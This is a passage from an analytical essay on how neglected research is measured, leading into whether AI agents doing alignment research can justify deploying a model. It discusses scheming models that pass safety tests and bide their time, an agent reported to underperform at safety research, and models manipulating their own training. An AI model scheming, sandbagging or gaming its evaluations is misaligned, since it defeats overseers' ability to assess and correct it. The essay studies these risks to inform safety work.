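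The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Even the US government's grants for exploratory and innovative research had the same imbalance. Yet data that could help someone plan an experiment already existed for 83% of the genes that had never had their own publication. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that at the current rate it would take at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently.

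Some of this neglect happens after the experiment. Biologists often run experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that little-studied genes are frequently hits in these experiments, but that researchers shift their focus to well-known genes when they summarise and write up the results. Someone who reads only the write-up might conclude that the experiment found nothing about the little-studied genes, even though the evidence was in the data.

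Even a nearly complete list of genes leaves out other parts of biology. Stoeger and colleagues mention that biologists long paid little attention to gene-control systems that don't rely on proteins, so the discovery of one such system was an enormous surprise. Counting papers per protein-coding gene could not have measured that neglect.

### Simulating a better search

The methods so far look for neglected topics. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues asked whether scientists chose topics efficiently. They treated biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, linking two if a paper reported a relationship between them, such as a drug that binds to a protein. They used millions of articles from 1976 to 2010 to work out which links scientists tended to explore.

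Scientists mostly studied molecules that were already well connected, and this preference became stronger over time. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that, according to a companion paper, they were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to report a new one. Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies and counted how many experiments each needed to uncover a given share of the network. The strategies that needed fewer experiments involved taking more risks as a field matured and looking for links between more distant molecules. Publishing failed experiments also made discovery faster, because other scientists didn't have to repeat them.

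A researcher who repeats a known link may be verifying it, so not all of the repetition is waste. Defining a discovery as a new link is also crude, as the science writer Philip Ball points out, because someone who works out how a familiar drug acts may add no link. Using this method to measure neglect is a further problem because the simulation scored each strategy by how quickly it found links that real scientists had found by the end of the period. A strategy therefore got no credit for finding a link that everyone had missed.

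### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

If scientists already keep to familiar topics, AI could make this better or worse. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied this question in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), using 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers (0.75%) that had used AI.

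To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the "diameter" of the region that each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields.

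Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI anyway. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, which is another version of the streetlight effect. Scientists' use of AI on a topic was related to the availability of data, but almost unrelated to the topic's funding priority or earlier impact.

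Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that they missed papers whose authors didn't mention using AI. In the abstract, they describe the result as a 4.63% fall in the volume of topics studied, but a smaller diameter doesn't mean that 4.63% of topics disappeared. AI papers may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts share terms such as "neural network". Even if AI papers cover less ground than other papers, they make science as a whole narrower only if scientists write them instead of broader work.

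The study also mostly covers older tools, such as programs that classify images, and its results for the latest generative AI are preliminary, so it isn't strong evidence about agents that choose their own experiments.

*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel on average and had more impact. This seems to point the other way, but both findings can be true. Suppose 100 biologists apply the same new AI method to the same protein data. Each paper may combine ideas that nobody had combined before, while the 100 papers together cover very little of biology.

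### Maps of AI safety research

Several groups have recently counted papers on AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It identified 2,328 safety papers and put each into one of 17 categories. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, had 657 papers, and alignment training had 457. Other categories had far fewer: scheming and deception had 34, control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) had 9, model organisms had 5, and the welfare of AI systems had 2.

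*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on ethics and society. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) used a keyword search to look for research on whether people who rely on AI lose their skills or become addicted to it. Among about 18,000 papers published in 2025, it found ten on threats to cognitive and mental health. Two papers were about addiction and none were about lost skills.

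| Map | What counts as safety | Share of 2025 papers | What it found thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Misalignment and risks from the most advanced models | 6.1% | Control, model organisms, AI welfare |
| Silva and Oduro | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control, catastrophes | 6.4% | Racial harm |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Mainly discrimination, harmful content, malicious use, false information | About 12% | Lost skills, addiction |

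The conferences overlap a good deal, so the different definitions probably account for much of the gap between 6% and 12%. Discrimination and false information were the two largest subjects in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count, but the other two maps put most papers on these subjects outside safety.

Definitions also affect which gaps a map can reveal. Silva and Oduro describe the definitions as their main design decision. The classifier had to give each paper exactly one main subject, and the definitions assigned discrimination to ethics. A paper mainly about racial discrimination therefore couldn't count as a safety paper, so it is unsurprising that no safety paper made race central. The finding that only eight mentioned race at all is more informative, because the definitions allowed safety papers to mention it.

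None of the 17 categories in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* concerns people losing their skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard did not count work on loss of control, and they acknowledge that their list of risks is incomplete. Neither map could therefore have revealed the research gap that the other did. A third list, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes secure infrastructure for evaluations, which has no category of its own in either map.

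A small count can also mislead because it leaves out some sources. Much AI safety research appears only in preprints, company reports and blog posts, as *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* acknowledges, so finding five conference papers on model organisms doesn't show that only five exist. A subject can also stop being counted as safety research once it is widely adopted. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on training models with human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the method becoming standard practice rather than a safety topic.

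These maps count papers without comparing them with need. Turning the counts into attention ratios requires estimating each subject's share of the total danger, and there is no equivalent of disability-adjusted life years for disasters that haven't happened. Scheming and deception make up 34 / 2,328 ≈ 1.5% of the safety papers at the three conferences. Someone who thinks they account for 30% of the danger will calculate a ratio of 0.05 and see severe neglect, while someone who thinks they account for 1% will calculate 1.5 and see slightly too much attention.

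Research agents could make such counts even less useful. Suppose an agent wrote 1,000 trivial papers on scheming and the conferences accepted them. Scheming would then make up 1,034 / 3,328 ≈ 31% of the safety papers, and the ratio of 0.05 would rise to about 1, although nobody had learned anything important.

### Questions without a row

All of these methods start from a list of questions, needs or objects, so they can't measure the neglect of a question that nobody has listed. In the 1930s, a map of research on the dangers of CFCs would have shown no gap for the ozone layer, because nobody had a reason to include it.

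Some methods partly avoid this limit. An open survey lets people add a row, as the asthma patients did, and can include the groups whose questions end up as undone science. A grid can draw attention to a combination that nobody had considered, even if every row and column is familiar. A simulated search can do the same for pairs of molecules, if it also gives credit for links that scientists haven't yet found. Capture-recapture can suggest how many items are missing without identifying them, but not if all the searchers tend to miss the same ones.

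A list like the genome is useful because it doesn't depend on what researchers find interesting. An AI developer could similarly list every tool a model can use. If the model had 60 tools and the agent's four hundred experiments involved only 22 of them, the developer would know that 38 were untested, without anyone having to imagine how they might be dangerous. But 60 tools also make 1,770 pairs, and some dangers may appear only when the model uses two tools together. The list would also omit how long the model works unattended, unless somebody thought to add it.

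## Does the objection defeat plans to let AI systems do alignment research?

A developer could set more research agents to work on the 38 untested tools and have independent checkers confirm every new result. According to the objection, this would still not be a safe basis for deploying the model. The argument runs as follows:

1. The decision to deploy depends on a set of questions, and overlooking or misjudging one of them can lead to disaster.
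2. Checking each result shows that the reported answers are correct. It doesn't show that anyone asked the right questions or combined the answers properly.
3. Research by AI agents will probably have important gaps that people don't notice.
4. People won't discover these gaps until the model has done serious harm.
5. Therefore, a developer who trusts the research because every result passed its checks may confidently deploy a dangerous model.

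The second premise is the most secure. Drug trials, sugar research and lists of hazards all provide examples of correct results that left out something important. But it's less obvious how someone could go wrong just by combining correct answers.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming is very unlikely. But all ten might rest on the same theory of how AI models work, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

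An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each paper reports one test, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model passes each test half the time if the shared assumption is true, and always passes if it is false, because the tests then check for the wrong signs. There is a 10% chance the assumption is false. Each paper can then correctly report that a scheming model would pass its test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

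The developer starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and the model passes all ten tests. If the developer treats the papers as independent, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025, so the probability of scheming falls to about 0.25%. But the assumption is either true for all ten papers or false for all ten, so a scheming model would pass every test with probability 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101, and the probability of scheming is 0.101 / 1.101 ≈ 9.2%.

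| Papers, all favourable | Probability of scheming if treated as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

Every paper is right, including about its own uncertainty, but the developer still underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 30. Another ninety papers of the same kind would hardly help. But if a single study of the assumption lowered the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, that study together with the ten papers would bring the probability of scheming down to about 1.1%. So this error in combining results is also a gap in coverage, because nobody studied whether the assumption behind all ten papers was true.

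A developer who knows about a shared assumption can allow for it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique to look inside a model, while others are unknown. The papers may share errors because the agents had the same training, because the human reviewers have the same biases, or because everyone uses the same methods. The connections between papers' errors can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out will be wrong at once.

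A developer could simplify the problem by having an agent pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's judgement of importance. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The agent scores well if a second agent can use those studies to predict what the original research concluded. People would have much less to check, but the first agent could get a perfect score without addressing any question the original research had missed.

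### Which research can people judge?

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they also have to ask whether an experiment was interesting and what it means, but new data or mathematics can settle many of their disagreements. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue, because they can't get an answer from a test before they need one. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it.

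Alignment research includes all three kinds. An agent can try to lower a number, such as how often a model flatters people, or run experiments on why the model does it. Carlsmith counts identifying new threats and building safety cases as conceptual research. Judging whether research covers the questions that matter seems conceptual too, since no experiment can show that nothing important is missing.

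This makes coverage hard but not impossible to judge. Carlsmith thinks automating the empirical work could help people evaluate the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people do better with AI help. They could test coverage similarly by removing an important study from a body of research and asking reviewers what is missing. Good results would show that the reviewers can find gaps like the ones researchers already knew how to create.

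Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic because they count steering research and judging its breadth among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Their evidence is mostly historical cases in which whole fields held on to bad ideas or rejected good ones. That is a reason to worry, but Bowkis and colleagues cite no experiment on how well people judge breadth.

### What Anthropic's agents achieved

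Anthropic has published two experiments that test how far agents can already do alignment research. In the first, Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels some data, making many mistakes, and the agents have to use those labels to train a stronger model. The score is the share of the lost performance that a method recovers:

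score = (trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% scores 15 / 20 = 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after another five days, which cost about $18,000. The humans had chosen the problem, the data and the scoring method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the company deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

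The methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and the second-best worsened performance on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one method, and in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that the others would fail too.

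The agents also needed help to explore widely. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, the agents kept trying a range of ideas. Without different starting points, they quickly settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

The second experiment covered ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score based on three to five public benchmarks, and then tried again.

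The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and almost always reduced the failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. So the agents hadn't simply learned to pass the tests they were given.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the humans, but the human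 figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

### What the experiments show about coverage

Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because researchers had already studied them widely and a deployed model could plausibly exhibit them. An earlier version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. That is true once the benchmarks exist, but fallible humans decided what the benchmarks should measure. The later version drops the phrase, and its title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

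The experiments are therefore strong evidence that agents can find fixes for problems that somebody has listed and learned to measure. They don't test whether agents can tell which problems belong on the list, so we can't infer that agents would be bad at this.

One of the side experiments does suggest that the list matters. When agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so the variety that people had built into the scoring was part of why the agents succeeded. The agents contributed less variety. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. Across the ten failures, there was no sign that exploring more kinds of ideas led to better scores, so an agent that is optimising only its score has little reason to explore.

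Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the version Sonnet trained had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, since Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. But the score covers the same ten failures, so the two versions could differ greatly on an eleventh failure. Chen and colleagues also warn that the finding doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

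### Could people keep control of the agenda?

One reply is that people can go on choosing the questions while agents do the work, as they did in both experiments. AI agents would then not be to blame for the gaps, and the third premise would be wrong. Automation could even improve people's choices. Wen and colleagues point out that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people have more time for those ideas.

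This reply answers the claim that using agents means giving up control of the agenda. But someone who controls the agenda can still leave things off it, as the makers of many hazard lists did. The agenda is also hard to separate from the work. If a person tells an agent to search for dangerous behaviour, the agent still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and what counts as a failure, and any of these choices can leave a gap.

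Keeping control also takes time. If 1,000 agents each deliver one result a day and ten people divide the results among themselves, each person has 100 to consider. Reviewing them all in an eight-hour day allows less than five minutes per result and leaves no time to think about what is missing. The reply works best if the developer limits research to what people can follow, which gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

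### Is human research any better?

Nearly all the failures of coverage in medicine, psychology and engineering came from humans working without AI. If the same gaps appear whoever does the research, they are no reason to prefer humans. The realistic alternative to automated research may also be much less research. A developer that plans to deploy a model next year won't wait ten years for people to study every danger, so research by agents could leave fewer gaps than human research alone would by then. Carlsmith argues that AI systems that match the best human researchers would let us do at least as well as people working without AI, but much faster.

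This is a good answer to anyone who would reject automated research and deploy the model anyway, but a poor one to someone who thinks nobody should deploy the model yet, because matching an inadequate standard doesn't make the model safe.

Agents may also fall below the human standard in ways that checkers don't notice. Developers train them partly on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer might not think to look for, because few human researchers would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. Thousands of agents with the same training are also more likely to share a blind spot than researchers from different laboratories are.

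Agents could do better than people in other respects. They don't need to publish a paper before their contract ends, and a developer can record all their work and rerun them. Nobody has yet compared the coverage of a large body of agent research with that of a similar body of human research, so we don't know which of these differences matters most.

### Could cheap research fill the gaps?

Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers used for training. A developer can run an agent for more than 37 hours for the price of one hour of a researcher's time. That makes it practical to study questions that people have always considered worthwhile but too dull, risky or laborious. For instance, an agent could test all 1,770 pairs of tools even if no human researcher wanted to.

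This reply fully answers the objection for gaps that exist only because researchers are scarce. But agents don't make every experiment quick. In the August experiment, each method took about half an hour to train. A developer could complete 1,440 of those training runs, one after another, in the time it takes to watch a model work unattended for a month. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only during work lasting days, and that alignment may therefore progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If the developer rewards agents only for delivering results, the agents will study the short tasks first, which is a new form of the streetlight effect.

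Making research easier also doesn't answer questions that nobody has thought of. To find those, the developer could ask agents to propose questions and have people judge them. This is promising because it's often much easier to recognise a good question than to think of one. For example, if nobody had considered what a model does when it runs unattended for a month, people would see why the question mattered as soon as an agent raised it.

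Chen and colleagues propose training a system to forecast new failures. It would learn from earlier generations of models, using only what people knew about one generation to predict failures in the next. A developer could test it on past failures. If it had predicted eight of the last ten new kinds of failure without hundreds of false alarms, the developer would have reason to take its next predictions seriously. Its predictions would still be less reliable for a model that can do something no earlier model could.

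People can judge only the questions an agent proposes. If it reports that no experiment is missing, they have nothing to examine. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms at safety research. An agent like that might propose fewer questions than it could have, even if every question it proposed was excellent. So having agents propose questions can improve coverage, but it can't certify that nothing important is missing.

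### How much coverage is enough?

The developer needs only enough coverage for the decision at hand, so the first premise is too strong if it means that the developer must answer every question. People make important decisions with incomplete information, and requiring complete coverage would rule out approving any aircraft or drug.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of serious harm, and research correctly puts the combined risk from all the listed dangers at 0.4%. If the list captures half of the total risk, the total is 0.8% and the developer can go ahead. If it captures only a quarter, the total is 1.6% and the developer should wait. The developer can therefore go ahead with an incomplete list if there is good reason to believe that it captures at least 40% of the total risk.

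This makes the task much easier and weakens the objection more than any other reply. But however carefully the developer checks the results, it still won't know whether the list captures 80% of the risk or 20%. It needs other evidence, such as how often independent teams find new dangers or how many surprises earlier models produced.

The developer can also accept larger gaps in a small, reversible trial than before giving the model control of a hospital's computers.

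### When correction comes too late

Science usually survives gaps and mistakes because people eventually find them. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. They had wasted effort on it, but they could start again. Even in medicine, where people may die before a mistake is corrected, the correction can still protect others. Once a large trial had counted the deaths among patients taking encainide and flecainide, doctors could stop prescribing those drugs.

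Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process. To find out directly whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe, a developer would have to give it the opportunity. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as simulated situations and weaker models, and infer how the powerful model would behave in reality. If the model is scheming, it may behave well until it has a chance to succeed, so a long record without accidents would be weak evidence of safety. Carlsmith contrasts this with capabilities research, where a developer can try again if a mistake ruins a training run. After a mistake in the case for a model's safety, there might not be a second chance.

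Mistakes could also spread from one model to the next. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each model that passes its assessment joins the agents that help assess its successor. Suppose each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Frequent releases also allow a mistake to affect more models before anyone notices it. If a developer releases a new model every four months and researchers take two years to notice a false assumption, six models will have been approved based on it.

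But the fourth premise doesn't hold for every gap. Many failures first appear in a mild form that customers quickly notice. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. If a failure is visible, limited and reversible, the developer can correct the research in time, as other scientists do.

The objection therefore defeats a plan to approve powerful models just because every result passed its checks. It doesn't defeat the broader plan of having agents do most of the research, provided that the developer has separate evidence about coverage and gives each model more freedom only in steps that people can reverse. This becomes difficult when the next step would give a model enough power to stop people from reversing it. Earlier steps can't fully test how the model will behave with that power, because it never had it before.
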